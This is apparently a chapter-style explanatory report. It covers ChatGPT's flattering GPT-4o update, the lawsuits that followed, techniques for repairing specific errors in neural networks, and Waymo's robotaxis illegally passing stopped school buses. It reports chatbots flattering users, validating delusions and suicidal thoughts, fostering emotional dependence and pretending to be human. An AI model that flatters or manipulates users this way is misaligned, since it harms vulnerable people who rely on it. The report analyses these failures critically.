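In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update was meant to recognise distressed users more reliably. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to a particular condition, whereas GPT-4o had offered a generic suggestion to call a crisis line. But it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but a smaller one in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

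Some users hated the change, saying that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Their complaint was reasonable, because most people who enjoyed the old manner had presumably come to no harm from it, and OpenAI had removed it mainly to protect others. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers can now pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". That suits people who know what they want, but those most easily harmed by constant agreement may also be the most likely to choose it.

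OpenAI had commercial reasons to respond to the complaints. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that October that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The expert comparisons suggest that the repair made ChatGPT more useful to people in a crisis. It also seems to have made ChatGPT less warm, judging by the complaints and Turley's message, though neither measures how much.

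Later results are mixed. In OpenAI's December 2025 scores, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 improved on that of GPT-5.1, from 0.684 to 0.915 on handling mental health and from 0.785 to 0.955 on avoiding emotional reliance. The faster version improved from 0.883 to 0.995 on mental health but slipped from 0.945 to 0.938 on emotional reliance. In real use, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. Some of this increase may reflect changes in what people asked, since a single model's rate often varies considerably from week to week.

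The rate is still only about one reply in 3,100. But ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and if each received a single reply from such a model, about 257,000 replies would encourage unhealthy reliance. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's tests on realistic traffic showed more overconfident answers and more pretending to be human, though the company suspected that the grader was raising false alarms. *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, a commentary, argues that OpenAI should assume the worst until it has investigated. That seems right when the same measurements help decide whether to release a model.

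### What the families and the states allege

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened without the conversations.

Many of the resulting lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, and the four-day update does not fully explain them. In March 2025, Altman was already receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them like nobody else did. That same month, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his death, began discussing suicide with the chatbot. Withdrawing the update could not have repaired whatever went wrong before its release.

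In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 of the suits, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination lets one court manage cases that raise similar questions, without deciding whether any of the allegations is true.

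Letting users choose ChatGPT's personality does not protect other people whom their conversations may harm. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His estate is also suing, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

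On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day.

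OpenAI has said that it did not intend the flattery of April 2025. What employees told the investigation supports the charge that the company put usage figures ahead of its own testers' doubts, but it does not show that anyone wanted the model to flatter people. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its parental controls and protections for younger users, and said that "no system can be perfect".

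If the states have to prove that OpenAI misled the public, what its staff knew and said may matter more than whether anyone can reproduce a particular conversation. A family suing over a death has to connect it to particular replies. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. A transcript can prove what the chatbot wrote, and rerunning the model could show how often it writes such things, but neither can show how Mathias would have responded to different replies.

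Sometimes the person who needs a transcript has never had access to it. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Before the order, only he and OpenAI could read the logs, which were his private conversations but might also have contained threats to her safety.

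The suits also make it riskier for OpenAI to explain its failures publicly. In their complaints, the states quote OpenAI's admissions about a separate incident involving its agents, and plaintiffs could use its frank account of the April update in the same way. A developer that expects this may publish less about its next failure. Users and outside researchers learned most of what they know about the April update from what OpenAI and its employees chose to tell them.

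## Changing a network's weights to remove particular errors

When a car's camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, developers usually retrain the network that labels the images, adding more pictures of the kind it got wrong. OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT's flattery by editing a prompt and then restoring an older model, but neither option helps much here, because the image network has no prompt to edit and its previous version may have been worse.

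Neural network repair tries to correct particular errors by changing a small number of weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The engineer starts with some inputs that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right, then looks for a change that corrects the wrong answers and keeps the right ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining can take days or weeks, can introduce new errors, and needs the original training data, which may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, takes less computation, but the network may lose some of what it learned earlier.

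Some errors in driving are also more dangerous than others. Mistaking a van for a lorry rarely matters, but failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal. Fuyuki Ishikawa and Paolo Arcaini, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, have worked with several groups on repair methods that account for this difference. Much of the detailed evidence, including some of theirs, comes from public collections of small everyday pictures, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen on a road.

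### Counting repairs and breaks

Two rates describe the result of a repair:

repair rate = targeted errors that the changed network gets right / all targeted errors

break rate = right answers that the changed network gets wrong / all answers that were right before

The repair rate is the share of errors that a repair fixes, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Both are most informative when measured on images not used in the repair. Right answers usually far outnumber errors, so a repair with a low break rate can still break more images than it fixes. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one particular confusion between two classes of image. Their method had a repair rate of 95.2% and a break rate of 0.9%, but the test set contained only 21 of these errors and about 9,118 right answers, so the method fixed 20 images and broke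 about 82.

By the same calculation, broken images outnumbered targeted repairs in all 18 tests. In the worst test, the method fixed about 12 images and broke about 490. It may also have corrected some untargeted errors, which neither rate includes. Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable because the break rate never exceeded 5.7%. It would be reasonable if the 20 repaired images showed pedestrians and the 82 broken ones were vans labelled as lorries, but the rates don't distinguish between kinds of error.

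A repair can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while introducing many new errors. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under the same conditions. On one set of images, Editable Training changed accuracy only from 65.54% to 65.48%, but 12.45% of all the test images went from right to wrong, so nearly as many must have gone from wrong to right. Such changes can be dangerous when people rely on their experience of the old network. The study gives the example of doctors who trust a diagnostic model on cases it used to get right but now gets wrong.

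### Searching for new values

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Arachne, which borrows its approach from tools that patch ordinary code automatically. The original version works in five steps:

1. Collect the failing images and 200 images that the network gets right.
2. Look only at the weights that feed the final layer. For each one, compute how strongly a small change would affect the error on the failing images, and keep the highest scorers.
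3. For each of those, compute how much it contributes to the output, which is the weight multiplied by the signal passing through it. Keep the weights that no other weight beats on both measures. In the early experiments about five remained.
4. Create 100 candidate sets of new values for these weights. Score each by how many failing images it fixes and how many passing images it keeps right, with some credit for getting closer to the right answer.
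5. Move each candidate towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. Stop after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on a deliberately under-trained classifier that often mistook cats for dogs. Arachne reduced that error by 21.3% on test images, largely by making the network more likely to answer "cat", so the network misclassified more dogs. Across all classes, it corrected the answers for 106 test images on average and made 98 correct answers wrong. Retraining on the same few examples corrected 549 and made 452 wrong. Retraining had the larger net gain, 97 images against 8, but Arachne changed far fewer of the network's other answers.

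Small side effects from repairs can add up. Sohn and colleagues also took a fully trained classifier and tried to repair 20 errors one after another, keeping each successful change. Fifteen attempts succeeded. None of them caused an error on the 200 correctly classified images used as a check, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 more errors. The effect varied, with one repair raising accuracy by 0.28 points and another lowering it by 0.64. A team that repairs a network after every complaint should therefore test it each time on a large set of images that no repair has used.

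RepTran, the 2026 method, adapts the search to transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image classifiers. It favours weights attached to units that are active on the failing images and whose activity varies differently on failing and passing images. Its average repair rate was 74.7%, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, but its break rate was also higher, at 1.5% compared with 0.2%.

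Most of that difference comes from how many weights each method changes. RepTran changed 472, and Arachne only 11 on average. When Ishimoto and colleagues let a version of Arachne change 472, the two methods were almost level on a score that combines both rates, with 0.914 against 0.908 on one set of images and 0.814 against 0.811 on the other. Changing 472 randomly chosen weights scored below 0.2. Finding suspect weights clearly helps, but the newer way of ranking them adds little once the search can change enough of them.

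### Repair with a proof

A search for a repair can fail without showing whether one exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead turn repairing one layer into a linear programme, a standard problem of minimising a quantity subject to straight-line constraints.

Changing a weight in an ordinary network can switch some of its units on or off, so the output may not change in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by making two copies of the network. One stays frozen and determines which units are on for each input, while the other computes the values. If the engineer changes a single layer of the second copy, the output for any given input changes in proportion to the edit.

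Their small example has one input and one output. The network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The engineer wants the first output to be between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the changes to three weights in the first layer, the new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The first requirement means that Δ₂ must be between 0.6 and 1. The smallest total change that meets both requirements is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For an image classifier, the constraints would instead require the score for "pedestrian" to exceed every other score on each failing image.

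The method can also cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a network that reads handwritten digits, whose accuracy fell from 96.5% to 20% in simulated fog. The engineer can require the right answer for every image on the line between a clear picture and its foggy version, which covers every amount of fog in between.

The proof covers only the inputs the engineer lists. It doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise the next pedestrian, or that its correct answers on other inputs will stay correct. Keeping the change to the weights small makes new errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

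Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with the three versions of PRoViT, a later provable method for image transformers. The table shows each version's average difference from RepTran when they all changed the same part of the network.

| Version of PRoViT | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Brief fine-tuning, then linear programme | +5% | −20% | +51% |

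The pure linear programme also failed to finish within 30 minutes in five of the nine tests on the larger set of images. Ishimoto and colleagues attribute the speed of fine-tuning to overfitting, meaning that it fits its few examples too closely. But fine-tuning had a higher repair rate than RepTran on unseen images. An engineer who cares mainly about one error and can tolerate some extra breaks might well prefer fine-tuning.

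### Comparison with retraining the whole network

In the broadest comparison, You and colleagues tested 16 repair methods on five image collections. They kept the images used for repair separate from those used for testing, which some of the original studies had not done.

| What the method changes | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
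| Selected neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Retraining and fine-tuning fixed about twice as many errors as the more selective methods, and introduced only slightly more new errors than the methods that change neurons. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and image collection fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and ten of those used methods that change the whole network. These figures cover all of a network's errors, so they aren't comparable with RepTran's 74.7%, which covers one kind of error at a time.

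The selective methods did especially badly on large networks. Arachne fixed about 0.3% of the errors of a 249-layer network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Three of the six retraining methods, which change the whole network, reduced its accuracy by more than 10%.

The repair and break rates miss some side effects. HUDD, one of the best methods for overall accuracy, made the network easier to fool with slightly altered images in every test. A method that changes selected layers worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on a set of faces. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) try to repair such bias by looking for the neurons that make a classifier err more often for one group than another. You and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners gave side effects as a reason for not using repair methods at all, and their results suggest this caution is justified.

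### Repairing language models

Developers of language models use a related technique, model editing, to change one fact in a model. The engineer supplies a prompt and the new answer. A method called ROME finds a layer involved in recalling the fact and writes the new association into it, while another, MEND, trains small helper networks to turn the example into a change of weights. Ishimoto and colleagues point out that repair has a harder goal. A repaired classifier has to get unseen pictures right, whereas an edited model has to give the new answer when someone rephrases the question. Like repair, editing can damage a model's other knowledge. Editable Training, the method above that turned so many right answers into wrong ones, is an editing method that prepares a network in advance so that later edits are easy.

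Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, tackle a broader fault, a model's tendency to produce abusive text. They start with prompts that each have an abusive continuation and an acceptable one, and with ordinary text that the model wrote itself. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Measure how sensitive the model's probability of producing a batch of abusive continuations is to the weights in each block, a group of layers.
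2. Select the most sensitive block and freeze all the others.
3. Change the selected block to make the acceptable continuations more likely, with a penalty if the model's predictions on ordinary text drift from those of the original.
4. Take the next batch and choose the block again.

The table gives averages for three models. An automatic rater scored abuse from 0 to 100, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

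| Method | Abuse | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, with the penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Training on preferences between the two continuations | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair without the penalty | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair | 4.9 | 19.0 |

*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), from the laboratory behind IRepair, describes the method as concentrating a repair on the small part of a model most responsible for an error. This is true of each round, but the selected part can change between rounds. When Imtiaz and colleagues selected the most sensitive block once and changed only that block, abuse stayed around 40 in two of the three models. In the third, where one block stood out clearly from the rest, it fell to 4.3, about as low as with the full method. So in the first two models the fault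 was spread over several blocks, and a finished repair may have changed much of the network.

Imtiaz and colleagues used three models, the largest with 1.6 billion parameters, and trained with a single random seed. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a repaired model still follows instructions or reasons correctly. Selective training is worth trying on a current model, but these results aren't yet a reason to expect the same gain.

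### When some errors matter more

All these methods need a rule for weighing repairs against breaks, and the rule is often implicit in a formula. RepTran's search maximises the share of right answers it keeps plus ten times the share of targeted errors it fixes. In the test described earlier, the search used 19 failing images and roughly 9,100 passing ones. Leaving aside the credit for near misses, each repair added 10/19, or about 0.53, to the score, and each break subtracted about 0.00011, so the search would have accepted up to about 4,800 breaks for one repair. Ishimoto and colleagues varied the multiplier from 1 to 10 and found no significant effect on the repair rate or the break rate. That is less surprising given that even a multiplier of 1 would have allowed about 480 breaks per repair.

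*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a case from the technology company Fujitsu in which errors introduced by a repair matter more. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues worked with Ishikawa on a network that sorts pictures of cars for security uses. Customers often expect an update to break nothing, as they would with ordinary software. The team's earlier tool, *NeuRecover* (2022), uses the history of a network's training to find weights that turned right answers into wrong ones. Nobody had recorded that history, so they used a simpler version without it.

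Giving more weight to the right answers reduced both breaks and repairs. When Nakagawa and colleagues tried to rule out breaks entirely, on both training and test images, they were typically left with one repair or none. Checking against 1,000 passing images instead of 500 gave worse results, probably because the formula used the share of images broken, so each break counted half as much. The formula also counted every repair equally, which favoured easy and common cases. In a car, that could mean correcting errors on many pedestrians in plain view while neglecting the few partly hidden by a parked van.

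*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Li Calsi, Duran, Arcaini, Ishikawa and colleagues, presents a repair tool called DistrRep. Partners in the automotive field assigned a risk level to each kind of misclassification. DistrRep first finds the best weight changes for each critical error separately, then merges them into one network, giving priority to the riskier errors where the changes conflict. Li Calsi and colleagues found it more effective on driving images than retraining or repair methods that ignore risk.

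A later study by You and colleagues ranked DistrRep last of the 16 methods for overall accuracy. The two results are compatible, because overall accuracy counts every error equally and DistrRep was designed to give some errors more weight than others. But a buyer who compares repair tools by overall accuracy would reject a tool meant to protect pedestrians.

### Two repairs for one pedestrian detector

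In a hypothetical example, a carmaker has two ways to repair a pedestrian detector. On the same test images, repair A lets the detector find 40 pedestrians it had missed but adds 900 false alarms, in which the car brakes when no pedestrian is there. Repair B finds 25 of the missed pedestrians and adds 150 false alarms.

Repair A finds 15 more pedestrians than repair B but causes 750 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra pedestrian. A is therefore better only for a party that considers a missed pedestrian worse than 50 false alarms. B is better than leaving the detector unchanged for any party that considers a missed pedestrian worse than six false alarms (150/25). The table shows the net benefit, measured in false alarms, for three possible weightings of a missed pedestrian.

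| One missed pedestrian is as bad as | Repair A | Repair B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −700 | −25 | No repair |
| 30 false alarms | 300 | 600 | B |
| 100 false alarms | 3,100 | 2,350 | A |

The middle row shows how a true claim can mislead. At 30 false alarms per pedestrian, a carmaker could truthfully tell a regulator that A does more good than harm, without mentioning that B does twice as much good.

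Engineers can settle much of this by running the search with many settings and plotting each result by how many pedestrians it finds and how many false alarms it adds. If a third repair found 20 pedestrians and added 300 false alarms, everyone could discard it, because B is better on both counts. The remaining repairs form the trade-off curve. Engineers can also measure how uncertain the curve is. If A's true advantage were 10 pedestrians instead of 15, the threshold would rise from 50 to 75.

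They also have to correct for differences between the mix of images in the test and on the road. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of test images but only 1% of road images. Per image, each repair would then fix a tenth as many misses on the road as in the test and add 1.1 times as many false alarms, so the threshold would rise from 50 to 550. Only measurement in traffic can confirm such a correction.

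No measurement can establish how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one pedestrian. Someone crossing the road would set the figure high. A passenger whom the car jolts several times a day might set it lower, and so might the driver behind, who could hit the car when it brakes for nothing. An insurer would look at the cost of claims. A regulator might refuse to set a figure and instead cap the number of false alarms, which could rule out A however many people it saved. The parties could also dispute whether all false alarms should count equally, since braking for nobody is a nuisance in a car park but can cause a crash on a motorway.

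The industry partners supplied DistrRep's risk levels. They know a lot about crashes, but they also sell the cars, and a pedestrians' group might have chosen different levels. If the carmaker in the example installs B, it has in effect treated a missed pedestrian as no worse than 50 false alarms, even if nobody there discussed the figure. Outsiders can work this out only if the carmaker tells them that A was available.

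## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped while its signals are on. Waymo changed its software that November, but some of its cars kept passing buses. A carmaker can test two repairs to a pedestrian detector on the same images, but Waymo's failure appears only in traffic, and outsiders have had to judge the repair from incomplete counts.

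### The release, the hotfix and the recall

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release, so the failure was a regression.

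The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. A news report of another Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, in Atlanta on the same date, led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the regulator noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely.

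Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of passes. On 30 October the company decided to issue a hotfix, a repair outside its normal release schedule, and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also changed other parts of how the cars behave around school buses.

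A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the form on 10 December. The company owned all 3,067 affected cars and had already updated them, so the recall didn't change how they drove, but it put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated repair to check. Comparisons of passes before and after the repair therefore need to use the November dates rather than the recall's.

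Austin's school district reported more passes in January 2026, and Talk1370 reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, added one from 25 March to its own inquiry. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the repair was adequate. According to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the regulator keeps the total confidential but says that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair failed.

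### Perception, planning and a wrong answer from Michigan

At least three kinds of error could make a car pass a stopped school bus. The car might fail to detect the bus's signals (a perception error), detect them and still decide to go (a planning error), or ask a remote worker for help and get a wrong answer. The defect in the recall was a planning error that a change in prediction had triggered.

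*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation for the Atlanta case, which was that the bus's lights and stop sign were out of the car's view. This explains why the car set off better than why it kept going. The car came from a side street on the bus's right and the stop arm was on the left, so its view could plausibly have been blocked at first. But it then turned across the front of the bus and drove down the bus's left side, past the extended arm.

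*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) uses video to reconstruct the best-documented case of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, and nobody was hit.

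The November hotfix, as Waymo describes it, would not have prevented this. It changed how the car weighs two goals, but here a stationary car moved because of what a person told it. A repair might require a second opinion before the car moves, or keep the car still whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

Most of the outside evidence comes from cameras on the buses, which film cars that pass while the stop arm is out. The footage proves that a car passed but doesn't show why. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), the regulator asked Waymo for the missing evidence on each incident: the car's own video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, any video of remote staff at work, and a synchronised picture of the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. These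 records could separate the possible causes. For example, if the car had detected the stop arm and still planned a path past the bus, the fault was in planning.

NHTSA also asked for any simulations. The recall report mentions only "successful validation" before Waymo released the hotfix. A convincing test would feed recorded sensor data from known cases of cars passing stopped school buses to the old software, to confirm that the car moves off, and then to the new software. As with an agent's trace, the recording is of little use once the new software acts differently. If it keeps the car still, a simulator has to generate what the sensors would detect from then on. The test should also include ambulances and other vehicles the car should make way for, because a car that waits too readily could block one.

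Austin ISD helped Waymo record the district's buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that the two had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". The Texas Tribune (2026) dates this to December, after the hotfix. So Waymo was probably still working on perception when it filed a recall that described a planning error.

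### From counts to rates

The published counts cover different places, periods and kinds of event.

| Counted by | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | August to November 2025 | 19 passes |
| Austin school district | August 2025 to January 2026 | About 24 passes |
| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 passes |
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations that it linked to the defect |

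At least seven of Austin's first 19 passes are not among Waymo's 12 citations. Some may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. The Atlanta count, from Education Week (2026), starts in May, three months before the faulty release. Waymo could therefore have fully repaired the defect it found, and truthfully said so, while its cars kept passing the district's stopped buses for other reasons.

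A count becomes a rate only when divided by exposure, the number of opportunities to fail. If k₁ passes occurred in E₁ encounters with stopped buses before the repair, and k₂ in E₂ encounters after it, the ratio of the two rates is

R = (k₂ / E₂) / (k₁ / E₁).

A ratio of 1 means the repair did not change the rate, and 0.5 means it halved the rate. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or roughly 0.8 per million miles. Miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because that figure would fall if Waymo merely added trips at night, when no school buses are running. The right measure is how many times each car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, but neither the recall report nor the coverage of the new query includes the answer.

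School weeks are a rough substitute. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* starts the district's count in the first week of classes in August. From then to 17 November is about 13 school weeks. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) puts the total at about two dozen by early to mid-January, roughly five school weeks later once the holidays are left out. Treating the first 19 passes as before the repair and the next five as after it gives

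R = (5 / 5) / (19 / 13) ≈ 0.68,

which would be a 32% fall. To find the margin of error, take the share of passes that came after the repair, 5 out of 24. The exact 95% interval for that share is 7.1% to 42.2%. Converting a share s to a ratio with (s / (1 − s)) × (13 / 5) gives an interval for R from 0.20 to 1.9. The counts are compatible with an 80% fall in the rate and with a 90% rise.

Even this wide interval depends on two guesses, the first being which passes came after the repair. According to The Robot Report, five of the first 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated its software. If we count those five in the later period and move the dividing line to 5 November, there were 14 passes in the first 11 weeks and 10 in the next seven. The ratio becomes 1.1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.7. Neither dividing date is exact, because on any day between 5 and 17 November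 some cars had the new software and others didn't. NHTSA asked for the exact version each car was running, which would show which passes came after the repair.

The other guess is that the cars met the same number of stopped buses each week. If encounters doubled after the repair because Waymo had more cars in Austin, R would be 0.34 (interval 0.10 to 0.95), and the same 24 passes would be evidence of improvement. If encounters halved, R would be about 1.4. The passes may also not be independent, since one misleading street layout could account for several. That would widen every interval.

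NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is also weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds, because the later period is much longer. If its count ran from August 2025 to early November 2026, it would have covered 13 school weeks before the repair and about 35 after it. If the cars also met stopped school buses at a steady rate, a repair that had no effect would leave 73% of the illegal passes in the later period. If only 51% were in that period, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 61%. Either share is a majority, so the statement doesn't show whether the repair helped. NHTSA can still doubt the repair without knowing the rate, because every pass is illegal.

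Waymo's claim of no citations since March would be stronger evidence if it holds up. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between late March and early November. At the winter's rate of one pass a week, Austin alone should have recorded about 20, and by the rule of three, zero passes in that time would put the rate below about 0.15 a week. But a pass doesn't always lead to a citation, as Waymo's own first case shows, and the calculation again assumes that the cars met as many buses as before.

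A clean record since March would also be weak evidence about the November hotfix, because Waymo releases new software regularly. Pan and colleagues treat every software change as a repair and recommend reliability growth, an approach that tracks the cumulative number of failures from one version to the next. If failures are plotted against encounters with stopped buses, the line should flatten after a good repair, and it would have steepened after the August release. Frequent releases make each version hard to judge, because evidence about one doesn't carry over to the next. At one pass a week, even an unrepaired version has a 5% chance of going three school weeks without a pass, so the street record alone can't show much about a version that Waymo replaces sooner.

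### The request to stay away at school hours

In a November 2025 letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. The district described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and said that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". District police Assistant Chief Pickford told The Texas Tribune that Waymo at first denied that its cars threatened students and refused to pause. The district repeated the request in January and said it was exploring legal action.

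Waymo responded by citing its safety record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's broader figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious ones. Peña later said he was confident that the cars were also safer than human drivers around school buses, and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. According to the recall report, the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus. This is a fair point, since a car that still detects pedestrians may be less dangerous in that position than a distracted driver.

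But an average over all pedestrians can hide a higher risk to a few of them. Suppose human drivers would injure 120 pedestrians over some distance, including two children at school buses, and driverless cars would injure ten over the same distance, including four children at buses. The driverless cars would injure a twelfth as many pedestrians but twice as many children at buses. Nothing suggests that Waymo's real record looks like this, but the twelvefold figure can't rule it out because children at buses make up so few of the pedestrians it covers. A city official deciding whether to allow robotaxis could reasonably give the average great weight. But the school district is responsible for the children at its buses, and safer streets elsewhere don't reduce the risk to them there.

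The district's argument also has a gap, because children might be no safer if human drivers took over the trips Waymo's cars make. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of illegal passes in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Pickford replies that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". He is comparing one driver with a whole fleet, which is likely to have some repeat violations. A fairer comparison would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, for Waymo and for other drivers, but nobody has published the number of encounters. Pickford is right, though, that tickets work differently on a fleet. They cost $300 each, so two dozen come to $7,200, and Waymo paid on time. The cars share their software, so only a change by the company can correct all of them.

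NHTSA asked in November 2025 whether Waymo had paused or planned to, as the district had requested, but did not order it to. The new query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall. The NTSB can only issue recommendations, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

During a pause, Waymo would have lost fares and its passengers would have lost a few hours of service each school day, but children would have been protected from any remaining faults. The company has accepted such losses elsewhere. In 2026, according to a later recall report published by NHTSA (2026), it restricted freeway driving because of a different defect until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. In that case Waymo took the approach the district had asked for,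 keeping its cars away from the danger until they were repaired, though freeway speeds may well justify more caution.

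## Crash records held by the maker: Cruise and Tesla

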